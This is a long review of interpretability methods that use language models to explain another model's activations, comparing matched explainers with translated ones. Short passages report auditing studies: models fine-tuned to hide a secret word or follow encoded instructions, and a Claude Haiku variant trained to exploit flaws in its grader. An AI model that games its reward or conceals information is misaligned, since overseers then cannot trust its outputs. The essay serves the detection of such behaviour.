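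These percentages are shares of different final scores, so they understate the gaps between the actual scores. The self-explainer scores about 54, the nearest-neighbour baseline 32 and Qwen 25. The untrained SelfIE baseline scores 40 and needs no labels, so with this little data a trained Qwen explainer is worse than an untrained copy of the target. On whole activations, the self-explainer reaches 89% of its final score, or about 44, and Qwen reaches 46%, or about 10.

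The small self-explainer also performs comparably to a nearest-neighbour baseline that has all the labels. It is about four points behind on the judge score but does better on the other three measures, which is why Li and colleagues describe self-explanation as roughly a hundred times more data-efficient.

The size of the projection explains Qwen's difficulty. Each layer's matrix is trained on only 1,024 features, which can span at most a quarter of a 4,096-dimensional space. The training loss does not depend on what the matrix does to the rest of the space. A new feature will usually have a large component there, so the explainer receives something close to noise. The self-explainer has no matrix to learn, so it uses all of its labels to learn the task.

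This matters because labels cost money. In a side experiment, Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having a language model explain 60,000 SAE features of Qwen3-8B, and kept roughly the best 45,000. At that price, labels for all the Llama features would cost about $68,000, and labels for the 0.8% sample about $530. Neuronpedia had already published labels for Llama-3.1-8B, but someone has to produce them for a new target.

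### The Gemma exception

Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, as the target. They report only judge scores on held-out features.

| Explainer | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B (itself) | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer only | 33.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 32.4 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 24.1 |

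The unrelated model again does worse than the target explaining itself, and this time it barely beats copying the nearest label. But the target's instruction-tuned version is the best explainer, by almost 14 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning matter more here than any slight misalignment the tuning caused. That seems right, and it limits the case for matching. The instruction-tuned model's lead over the base model (13.7 points) is larger than the base model's lead over Llama (9.0 points). General ability, or at least practice in answering questions, can therefore help more than an exact match, provided the explainer is still closely related to the target.

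The experiment does not show whether a more capable explainer could also make up for being unrelated to its target. The Llama explainer was a base model too, and the paper does not test an instruction-tuned Llama on Gemma. If instruction tuning had helped Llama as much as it helped Gemma, Llama would have scored about 48 and beaten Gemma explaining itself. There is some reason to doubt a gain that large, because instruction tuning made almost no difference to the judge score when Llama-3.1-8B was the target. It is unclear why the effect differed so much between Gemma and Llama.

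Li and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanation on two other tasks, predicting the effects of changes to a model's activations or prompt. The pattern holds for more than one target and more than one kind of question.

### Oracles that can read fine-tuned variants

Most people who build explainers for practical use already start from the target model. Karvonen and colleagues built explainers called Activation Oracles for four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of its target and learned from that target's activations. About 600,000 of its million training examples were requests for the text before or after an activation, 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 were questions about the target's instructions.

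Starting from the target is also convenient because, for the open models, one set of weights can serve as both target and oracle. The oracle consists of the target's weights plus a LoRA addition. When Karvonen and colleagues need an activation for training, they switch the addition off and run the original model, then switch it back on and train the oracle. This way, they don't need to store activations in advance.

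The more important question is whether an oracle still works after its target is fine-tuned. Developers fine-tune their models constantly, and an auditor may want to know what a particular round of fine-tuning did. The method would be much less useful if every variant needed its own oracle, so Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on the original model and applied it to fine-tuned variants without further training.

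One test used 20 variants of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to help the user guess a secret word without stating it. The word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The researchers asked a variant for its word, which it refused to reveal, then inserted its activations from that prompt into the oracle and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In a second test, variants of Llama-3.3-70B followed a hidden, encoded instruction. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, but prompting the variants in the right way worked better than either. Oracles for the open models did worse, at about 14%, on facts about invented people that variants had learned in fine-tuning.

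An oracle may be able to interpret a fine-tuned model it was not trained on because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes them only a little. Every layer depends on the layout of the residual stream, so rearranging that layout would disrupt the whole model, and nothing in fine-tuning rewards doing so. Fine-tuning is more likely to add new information to the existing layout, where the oracle can interpret it. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described the base model's features as well as the base model did.

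A shared layout also lets researchers subtract one model's activations from another's. Subtracting a Llama activation from a Qwen activation would produce a meaningless vector, because their coordinates do not correspond. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave each original model and its fine-tuned variant the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, subtracted the activations and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions and questioned the models could usually name the subject of the bad advice. It scored about 2 out of 5 on the researchers' scale, the same as an agent using an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

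These variants were all narrow modifications of the original model, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that post-training for real products changes a model in more ways. They also did not test an unrelated explainer on the same tasks. Their results show that a related explainer is good enough to be useful, but they rely on Li and colleagues for the claim that it is better than an unrelated one.

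### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

Both methods so far need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. They train two models together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error

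$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the verbalizer has a reason to include it. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, much like the $R^2$ of a fitted map, so always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

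Both models start as copies of the target, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. A matched model suits the reconstructor because, when it processes a description, its last layer produces a vector already in the target's format. One further affine map (a matrix plus a shift) then makes the final adjustments. If the reconstructor came from another family, that map would have to do the entire conversion to the target's format.

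A matching explainer still needs training. An untrained copy produced nonsense when it received an activation in place of a word. The researchers first fine-tuned both models on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer generates several descriptions and learns to favour those that lead to better reconstructions. This raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

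Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The method has the advantage of describing an activation without being given a question, so no one had to think of asking about Russian.

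In a more formal test, auditing agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, partly from invented research documents, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, but agents with SAEs did not reliably do so. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, as it would in an audit of a real product. Its weights therefore carried traces of the invented documents, although its training text did not include them.

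One can see this as the best argument for matching or as a reason for caution. A copy of the target shares its knowledge, so it can describe things that an unrelated model has never learned. But when the copy mentions the documents, it is hard to tell whether the information came from the activation or from the copy's own memory. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the target was computing at a particular token.

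### Adapters that leave the model unchanged

Fine-tuning makes even a perfect copy drift away from the target. Pepper and colleagues avoid this by freezing the model and training only a small adapter, which converts a vector before the model reads it. Their simplest version is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is one fixed vector. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,097 trained numbers in total. The adapter can lengthen a vector and shift it, but it can't rotate it, so it has no means of translating between two different layouts. If it works, the vector's direction must already carry meaning for the model that reads it.

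The average loss on new SAE features was 4.83 with untrained insertion. Training $\alpha$ alone reduced it to 4.54, and adding $b$ reduced it to 1.79. The best of the larger adapters reached 1.62. Most of the improvement comes from $b$, which is the same vector for every feature. When Pepper and colleagues gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels, so $b$ partly contributes their format.

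Better formatting alone can lower the loss, so they also checked the content of the descriptions. They had the model write short texts that fit each description and counted how often the feature responded to them. For one set of Llama-3.1-8B features, the simple adapter's descriptions succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.4% for untrained insertion and 50.8% for the labels used in training. An oracle built with LoRA on the same data reached 62.3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly larger adapter reached 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the labels.

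An explainer can outperform the labels it learned from because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over tens of thousands of examples, much as a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points around it. In one example, the original label, shared by 50 other features, was only that the assistant should complete a piece of code. Texts written to fit it activated the feature 2% of the time. The adapter's description included event listeners and callback functions, and texts written to fit that description activated the feature every time. Pepper and colleagues admit that they chose a flattering example. On a different test, which measures whether a description can be used to pick out the texts that activate a feature, the best adapter for another set of 8B features only equalled the original labels.

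A matched explainer also improves along with its target. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters for four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and measured how well each could identify a topic from its vector. Larger models contain more information about most topics, so the researchers compared each score with how well the same model could describe the topic without naming it when asked directly. The gap between the two was smaller for larger models. A fixed small explainer would not improve in this way when its target became larger.

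### What a new explainer for every model costs

The main practical objection to matching is that each new model needs its own explainer. Training one does not take much compute, at least for the simpler methods. The figures below are for different types of Nvidia chip, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Explainer | Target | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 7B to 14B models | 4–6 A100-hours |
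| Adapter | 70B to 72B models | 27–45 A100-hours |
| Activation Oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours |
| Activation Oracle | Gemma-2-9B | 12 H100-hours |
| Activation Oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200-hours |
| Natural language autoencoder (reinforcement learning only) | Gemma-3-27B | about 580 H100-hours |

One explainer can also serve a group of model variants. Besides the oracle results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer between versions of the same Claude model, although they did not study this carefully. So the number of explainers needed is closer to one per base model than one per release.

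Training data can be a bigger obstacle, because many models have no public SAEs and so no labeled features. Pepper and colleagues instead used prompts of the form "Tell me about bananas" for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. From the model's activation for each prompt, they subtracted the average over all topics. The topic descriptions cost about $300 to generate and can be reused for any model, since only the activations have to be recomputed. Adapters trained on topics identified new topics far better than adapters trained on SAE features did, but they did worse on the SAE features themselves.

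The computing needed to run a matched explainer is harder to reduce. An explainer that starts as a full copy is as large as its target, and Anthropic notes in a summary of the oracle work that answering one question about an activation takes more computing than producing the activation did. Natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore means generating about five million tokens with a model the size of the target, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

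## The case for training a translator between unrelated models

An explainer that starts as a copy of its target is as large as the target, and every new base model needs its own explainer. A trained map could reduce both the size and the number of explainers if it converted the activations of many models into inputs for a single, smaller explainer. Researchers who take this approach treat the mismatch between two models' activations as an engineering problem. They attribute the low scores of the unrelated explainers in the experiments by Li and colleagues to poorly trained projections, and they expect a better map to raise those scores.

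Vision-language models offer a precedent. Their developers train a small network to convert an image model's output into vectors that a language model can take as input in place of words. Two language models have more in common than a language model and an image model, because both were trained on text, so converting between them might be easier.

### An affine map within one family

The idea first appears in work by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, a general scheme for moving activations from one prompt to another. They take the target's activation at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, apply a function $f$, and overwrite an activation in the explainer, which is processing a different prompt:

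$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\,\ell}_i)$$

If both models are the same, $f$ can leave the vector unchanged, as in SelfIE. For two different models, they fit an affine map by least squares:

$$\min_{A,b}\ \sum_{s}\lVert A h_s + b - h^*_s\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_s$ is the target's activation for text $s$ and $h^*_s$ is the explainer's activation for the same text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted the translator on 10,000 text samples and tested it on another 2,000. They mapped activations from Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on the first Llama, into Vicuna 13B, and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. The explainers had no training for the task.

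One test inserted the mapped activation at the end of a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, which makes the explainer likely to name whatever the vector represents. The explainer's top guess matched the target's next-token prediction in up to 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. These are the best results over many pairs of layers, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, searching over layers would not produce such high match rates by chance. Inserting the activation at an early layer of the larger model worked best.

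In the other test, the prompt listed three names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder for the activation of a new name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the resulting descriptions with Wikipedia's for 200 well-known and 200 obscure names. The benefit of mapping activations into a larger model depended on how well that model could describe them. Vicuna 13B generally described the 7B model's activations better than the 7B model did. Pythia 12B brought no such gain, because it was worse than Pythia 6.9B at this task even with its own activations.

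The Vicuna result is encouraging for such a simple method, but the two models belong to the same family. The map is also a least-squares fit, so very large coordinates can distort it, and they are a bigger problem between models from different families.

### How the Universal Activation Verbalizer works

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the map on the explainer's output instead. The main target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, and the explainer is usually Qwen3-4B, whose vectors have 2,560. The map is an adapter that turns one Llama activation, from layer 27, into 64 vectors of the explainer's width, which replace 64 words at the start of the explainer's prompt. The explainer never receives the text that produced the activation. "Universal" describes only the explainer, since each target model and each layer needs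 its own adapter.

Training has two stages. In Stage 1 the explainer is frozen, and the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the explainer can reconstruct the original text. For an activation $h_i$ at token $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = -\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}\log p\big(t_j \mid A(h_i),\ t_{<j}\big)$$

where $A$ is the adapter and $t_0,\dots,t_i$ are the tokens up to that point. At each step the explainer also receives the correct earlier tokens. A language model can guess many words from those alone, so the adapter learns most from words that are hard to guess, such as names.

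In Stage 2, the explainer answers questions about the text. The adapter keeps training, together with a LoRA addition to the explainer, on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exp}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p\big(y_j \mid A(h_i),\ x,\ y_{<j}\big)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the answer. For example, one test passage says that Bacqueville is a commune in Normandy, in northern France. The explainer receives the adapted activation and a question about which country the place is in, and should answer "France".

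Zhao and colleagues tried two adapter designs, both borrowed from vision-language models. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that passes the activation through a hidden layer twice as wide and then produces all the output vectors at once. This requires a huge output layer, and their best MLP adapter has 860 million trained parameters.

The other design, a Q-Former, begins with a linear map that turns the activation into eight vectors of the explainer's width. It also has 64 learned query vectors, which are the same for every input. Attention then fills each query with a mixture of the eight activation-dependent vectors:

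$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the queries, $K$ and $V$ come from the eight vectors, and $d_h$ is the width of one attention head. After two rounds of attention, each with a small feed-forward network, the 64 queries become the explainer's input. The Q-Former has 241 million trained parameters and reached a validation loss of 1.639, against 1.674 for the best MLP. The runs also differed in other training settings, so the losses alone do not show which design is better. The Q-Former is much smaller than the MLP and became the default.

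The Q-Former is far larger than any translator in the experiments that favoured matching. In those experiments, the projection from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B was a matrix of 16.8 million entries that mapped each vector to a single vector. The Q-Former is nonlinear and can spread the contents of an activation over 64 positions.

The training texts are at most 64 tokens long and include Wikipedia passages, scientific abstracts, news, film reviews, tweets and requests to chatbots. The Stage 1 collection holds about 469,000 texts. Zhao and colleagues set some aside and trained on roughly 357,000. For Stage 2, Qwen3-14B wrote about 950,000 question-answer pairs. Questions about Wikipedia passages had to use "this person" or "this place" instead of the name, so that the explainer couldn't simply recall the answer.

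A second adaptation strategy, adapter-only transfer, saves part of this work. After Qwen3-4B has learned to answer questions about one target's activations, Zhao and colleagues freeze this explainer and its LoRA weights, then train a new adapter from scratch for the next target. If this works, the skill of answering questions about activations does not depend on which model produced them.

### Llama's activations, read by Llama and by Qwen

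The test set has 1,500 questions, of which 700 ask for specific facts, 207 ask for the gist of the text, and the rest ask about things such as topic or tone. Two scores compare each answer with a reference. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, while BERTScore compares vector representations of the words, so paraphrases can also score well. Neither is a good test of whether an answer is true. If the reference is "a commune in northern France", then "a village in northern France" and "a commune in northern Spain" both get a ROUGE-L of 0.8.

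The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Zhao and colleagues trained Activation Oracles and LatentQA for comparison, with Llama explaining its own activations, and ran two untrained methods.

| Method | Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BERTScore, fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 0.286 | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 0.285 | 0.370 | 0.408 |
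| UAV | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Activation Oracle | Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.397 |
| UAV, adapter-only transfer | Qwen3-4B | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| Patchscopes, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 0.071 | −0.147 | −0.322 |
| SelfIE, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 0.066 | −0.136 | −0.285 |

Qwen3-4B reaches about 96% of Llama's ROUGE-L score and 97% of its BERTScore, and it scores slightly higher than an Activation Oracle built from Llama. On the 1,500 paired answers, Llama scores 0.012 higher than Qwen on ROUGE-L, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.022, and 0.010 higher on BERTScore, with an interval that just reaches zero. When Gemma-3-4B is the target, one explainer scores higher on ROUGE-L and the other on BERTScore. Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-explanation is usually somewhat better than explanation by another model, most consistently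 on questions about facts, but that the two are largely comparable.

That summary fits these numbers, but the earlier experiments on whole activations gave very different results, with Qwen3-8B scoring less than half as much as the self-explainer. Qwen3-4B is also half Llama's size, which should put it at a disadvantage. A 14B Qwen explainer scored slightly higher than Llama did when explaining itself.

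But all the scores are low, and weak explainers can get similar scores. Zhao and colleagues had two language models check a sample of answers against the source text, apparently in the setting where Qwen3-4B explains itself. The two models rated the details as at least partly supported in only 24–30% of answers to fact questions and 4–6% of gists. They rated the topic as roughly right in 64–70% of answers to fact questions. A comparison at this level mostly measures how well each explainer recovers the subject of a short text, and a mismatch between models that blurs finer details might barely affect it.

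Adapter-only transfer lowers Qwen's scores on Llama's activations by another 0.017 in ROUGE-L and 0.023 in BERTScore. In the other direction, an explainer tuned on Llama's activations scored 0.347 in BERTScore when given a new adapter for Qwen's activations, against 0.344 for Qwen trained on its own activations from the start. According to an appendix, the original run in which Qwen explained its own activations used older settings, including a LoRA addition of rank 16 instead of 64. That could explain why the transferred explainer did slightly better, and also part of the loss on Llama's activations if the reused addition came from the same run. Either way, the explainer's tuning transfers well enough to be worth reusing.

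### Preference training closes the gap, with a catch

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. The explainer tries to reconstruct the source text, and another model, Qwen3-32B, answers questions using only the reconstruction. This makes errors easier to trace because anyone can read the intermediate text.

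After ordinary training, the explainer writes eight reconstructions of each text. Each one gets a reward

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

where $G$ and $D$ measure how well the reconstruction supports questions about the gist and a detail, and $A$ measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers. Preference training then makes the explainer more likely to produce high-reward reconstructions and less likely to produce low-reward ones. Further rounds repeat the process from the improved model. The scores below are averages of gist and detail for Llama-3.1-8B's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

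| Training | Llama-3.1-8B explains itself | Qwen3-4B explains Llama |
|---|---|---|
| UAV, trained again on the new data | 0.492 | 0.439 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.458 | 0.389 |
| One round of preference training | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| Four rounds | 0.608 | 0.624 |

The first row is less favourable to translation than the original paper's result, because the matched explainer now leads by 0.053. After four rounds, the unrelated explainer is ahead. The same happened with Mistral-Small-24B as the target, where Qwen3-4B reached 0.638 and Mistral itself reached 0.587.

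I would be an odd coincidence if a foreign explainer really had better access to Llama's activations than Llama.

Qwen3-32B supplied the gist and detail rewards during training and also graded the final test, so the explainers may have scored well partly by learning what this judge rewards. The share of reconstructions consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from under 2% before preference training to 37% for Qwen and 28% for Llama after four rounds. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded further tests on harmful requests and clinical notes, but Zhao and colleagues ran those only with Llama explaining itself. The results show that the training method can matter more than the match between models, but they are weaker evidence that the unrelated explainer is better.

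### Directions that still work after translation

Steering tests the map more directly than descriptions do, because descriptions also depend on the explainer's writing. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector found in one model still works in another after the map converts it, the map has preserved something the second model uses.

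Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They trained an upward map $\mathcal{T}_\uparrow$ and a downward map $\mathcal{T}_\downarrow$ together. Besides predicting each model's activations from the other's, the maps had to undo each other, which adds penalties such as

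$$\alpha\,\lVert \mathcal{T}_\downarrow(\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\rVert_2^2$$

The Gemma maps were used to transfer vectors that change the language of a reply. A converted vector could make the other model answer in a language the prompt hadn't asked for, such as another European language. The transfer worked almost completely for some languages and hardly at all for others, and it tended to work better for common languages.

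The same maps can move a whole SAE. An activation from the larger model goes down through $\mathcal{T}_\downarrow$, through the smaller model's SAE, and back up through $\mathcal{T}_\uparrow$. Because the maps are affine, the combination is itself an SAE for the larger model, with encoder and decoder matrices

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow$$

where $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps. The transferred SAE was a poor substitute for one trained on the larger model. For Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. It can only detect features in the part of the larger space that the smaller model's dimensions reach. As a starting point for further training, though, it saved 30–50% of the computing needed to reach high accuracy in the Pythia pair.

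The two matrices also show that "the feature's direction" can mean two things. The encoder direction detects a feature and the decoder direction writes it, and they need different conversions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states the general rule for models $A$ and $B$:

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

where $\delta$ is a steering direction and $w$ is a probe, a direction whose inner product with the activation detects a property. Suppose $B$ is a copy of $A$ with its first coordinate doubled. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because it must cancel the doubling. The cosine between the results is only 0.8. A pure rotation would convert both in the same way. Li and colleagues define a feature's response by an inner product, as for a probe, but a projection fitted to predict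 the explainer's activations converts vectors as for steering. Fine-tuning may correct for this, but it is one more thing an unrelated explainer has to learn.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues also studied which features survive the transfer between models. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering animals. They classed features that stayed active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. A map's average score can therefore hide the complete loss of some features, often the ones a person would most want described.

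All of that evidence comes from pairs within a family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues cite earlier transfers of steering vectors in safety applications, by Oozeer and colleagues among others, but left maps between families as future work for their own method. For vision-language models, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports transfers between different architectures, although mapping did not help every pair of models. The maps came from activations on 3,000 ordinary images, with no emotion labels. Converted emotion vectors steered the other model selectively even where their cosine similarity with its own emotion vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29, which is well above chance but lower than most people would expect of a vector that works.

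However, steering is an easy test to pass. *The Master Key Hypothesis* notes that most demonstrations of transfer concern safety, jailbreaks or style, and often use crude measures, such as whether a reply contains a refusal phrase.

 

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter measure, correct answers on reasoning benchmarks. Success on even a strict measure of behaviour may be weak evidence of good explanation, because a direction can work well even if the descriptions behind it leave out most of the activation. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used a natural language autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B to build a direction that makes the model check its own work less often. Affine maps transferred the direction to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters, and it shortened their answers to mathematics questions by 30–35%. Yet the autoencoder recovered only about 30% of the variance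 in Qwen3-1.7B's own activations on reasoning text, the kind of text the direction came from, compared with 63% on web and chat text.

### Text content, feature meaning and training data

A defender of matched explainers can object that UAV addresses a different problem. Questions about an activation from a real passage tend to be about the passage's content, which any competent language model represents. An SAE feature's meaning instead lies in what many different texts have in common, and some features may reflect distinctions that only the target model represents.

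The objection is a serious one, because skill at one kind of question does not automatically carry over to another. When Zhao and colleagues trained UAV only on classification and gist questions, its BERTScore on fact questions was 0.143. Training on all three kinds raised it to 0.361. An explainer that has never seen a feature label would probably describe features badly. But training on all three kinds did not require repeating Stage 1, so feature labels could presumably be added as another task, though Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

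Some evidence on feature meaning comes from a method that doesn't train an explainer. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) map labeled SAE features of Gemma 2 2B into models from other families, including Llama, Qwen and Ministral. They run the same 500,000 texts through both models, record each feature's strongest response to each text, and fit a Procrustes map between the two sets of responses. The map turns a label such as "chess" into a direction in the other model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chess label led to a unit in layer 3 that responds to descriptions of chess moves, and a label about dreams led to one that responds to text about dreams. They report that the Procrustes map did better than the alternatives they tried, both for finding features and for steering.

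These examples show that a rotation can map some meanings between model families, but the examples are topics, which are the easiest case. The method records only the strongest response to a whole text, not where it occurs, so it should have trouble with a feature like EleutherAI's, which responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". And a borrowed label can only name concepts that Gemma's dictionary already contains.

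The earlier experiments weaken the objection in one respect. UAV does well on whole activations, on which Qwen3-8B failed in the tests by Li and colleagues. The two studies use different scores, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, the contrast fits the idea that the earlier projection failed because it was trained only on single features.

The other complaint, that UAV needs far more data, is true for a single translator. UAV trains one adapter for one layer on about 1.3 million examples, while each of the earlier projections had at most about 131,000 labeled features from its layer. Across all 31 layers, however, the earlier explainers were trained on about four million labels, so they did not use less data in total. Much of UAV's data is also easy to obtain. Stage 1 needs no labels, only text to run through the target, and the Stage 2 questions are about the texts, so researchers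 can reuse them for any target.

Matching still has its clearest advantage when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labels per layer, Llama could already explain its own features tolerably and Qwen could not. The smallest Stage 2 set that Zhao and colleagues tried was nearly 200 times larger, at 200,000 pairs. Training an adapter on unlabeled text beforehand might narrow the difference between Llama and Qwen, since the labels would then only have to teach the task. The one related result gives some support for this, as fitting the 70B model's projection to ordinary activations before fine-tuning recovered part of its loss.

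## The objection that explainers report their own knowledge

Suppose Llama processes the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and an explainer that receives only Llama's activations answers that the country's currency is the New Zealand dollar. The answer is correct, but the activations may have carried little more than the words of the passage, and the explainer may have added the currency from its own training. The answer would then show what the explainer had learned instead of what Llama had learned.

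Millicent Li and colleagues raise this objection against explainers in general, including those that start as copies of their targets. They ask whether a description contains privileged information, meaning information available from the target's internal state but not from prompting the target. This question is separate from which model explains a target best, because a copy of Llama could be the best available explainer of Llama and still report nothing beyond the text Llama had read.

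### Answers from the text alone

The coin example comes from a set of questions that earlier studies used to test explainers. Li and colleagues ran these questions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a copy of Llama trained by the LatentQA method as the explainer. The explainer received the activations of every token in a passage but not the passage itself. For comparison, an ordinary copy of Llama received only the passage and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

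They then trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct passages from their layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a public collection. It reproduced the test passages almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of the overlap between two texts. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed passages.

| Question | Explainer with activations | Llama with the text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
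|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The explainer leads only on the two questions about athletes. Even that lead may be partly due to the 20-token limit, which penalises an ordinary chat model for long-winded answers. When Mistral's Ministral-8B was both target and explainer, the text alone did better than the activations, at 0.68 against 0.61.

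Untrained patching, which uses the activation of a single token, averaged 0.38 on Llama. It reached 0.49 in a rerun that used a different order, which suggests the method is unstable. One activation holds much less of the text. For example, the best reconstruction model turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An ordinary Llama that answered from such rough reconstructions still averaged about 0.31. Patching activations from the same layer into a single layer of the explainer averaged about 0.10.

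An explainer could get these scores either by reading Llama's conclusions or by recovering the passage and answering for itself, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. Researchers call this kind of recovery "text inversion". Explainers are likely to learn it because much of the training for Activation Oracles, and the whole first stage for the Universal Activation Verbalizer, directly reward it.

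The wording of a question can also change the answer, even when the activations stay the same. In the coin example, the explainer named the fifty-cent coin when asked for the "official currency" and the New Zealand dollar when asked for the "monetary unit". It agreed when told that the currency must be the shekel.

### Giving the explainer and the target different knowledge

Li and colleagues tested where the answers come from by training the target on facts that the explainer had never seen. They invented 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these texts. They then ran this target on the sentence "My name is", followed by one of the names, and asked the explainer about that person. The sentence contains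 no fact except the name, so the explainer cannot get the answer by text inversion alone.

The data has three versions. In the stereotyped version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and plays cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the same facts at random, so Aziz comes from France and skis. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, including the names. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

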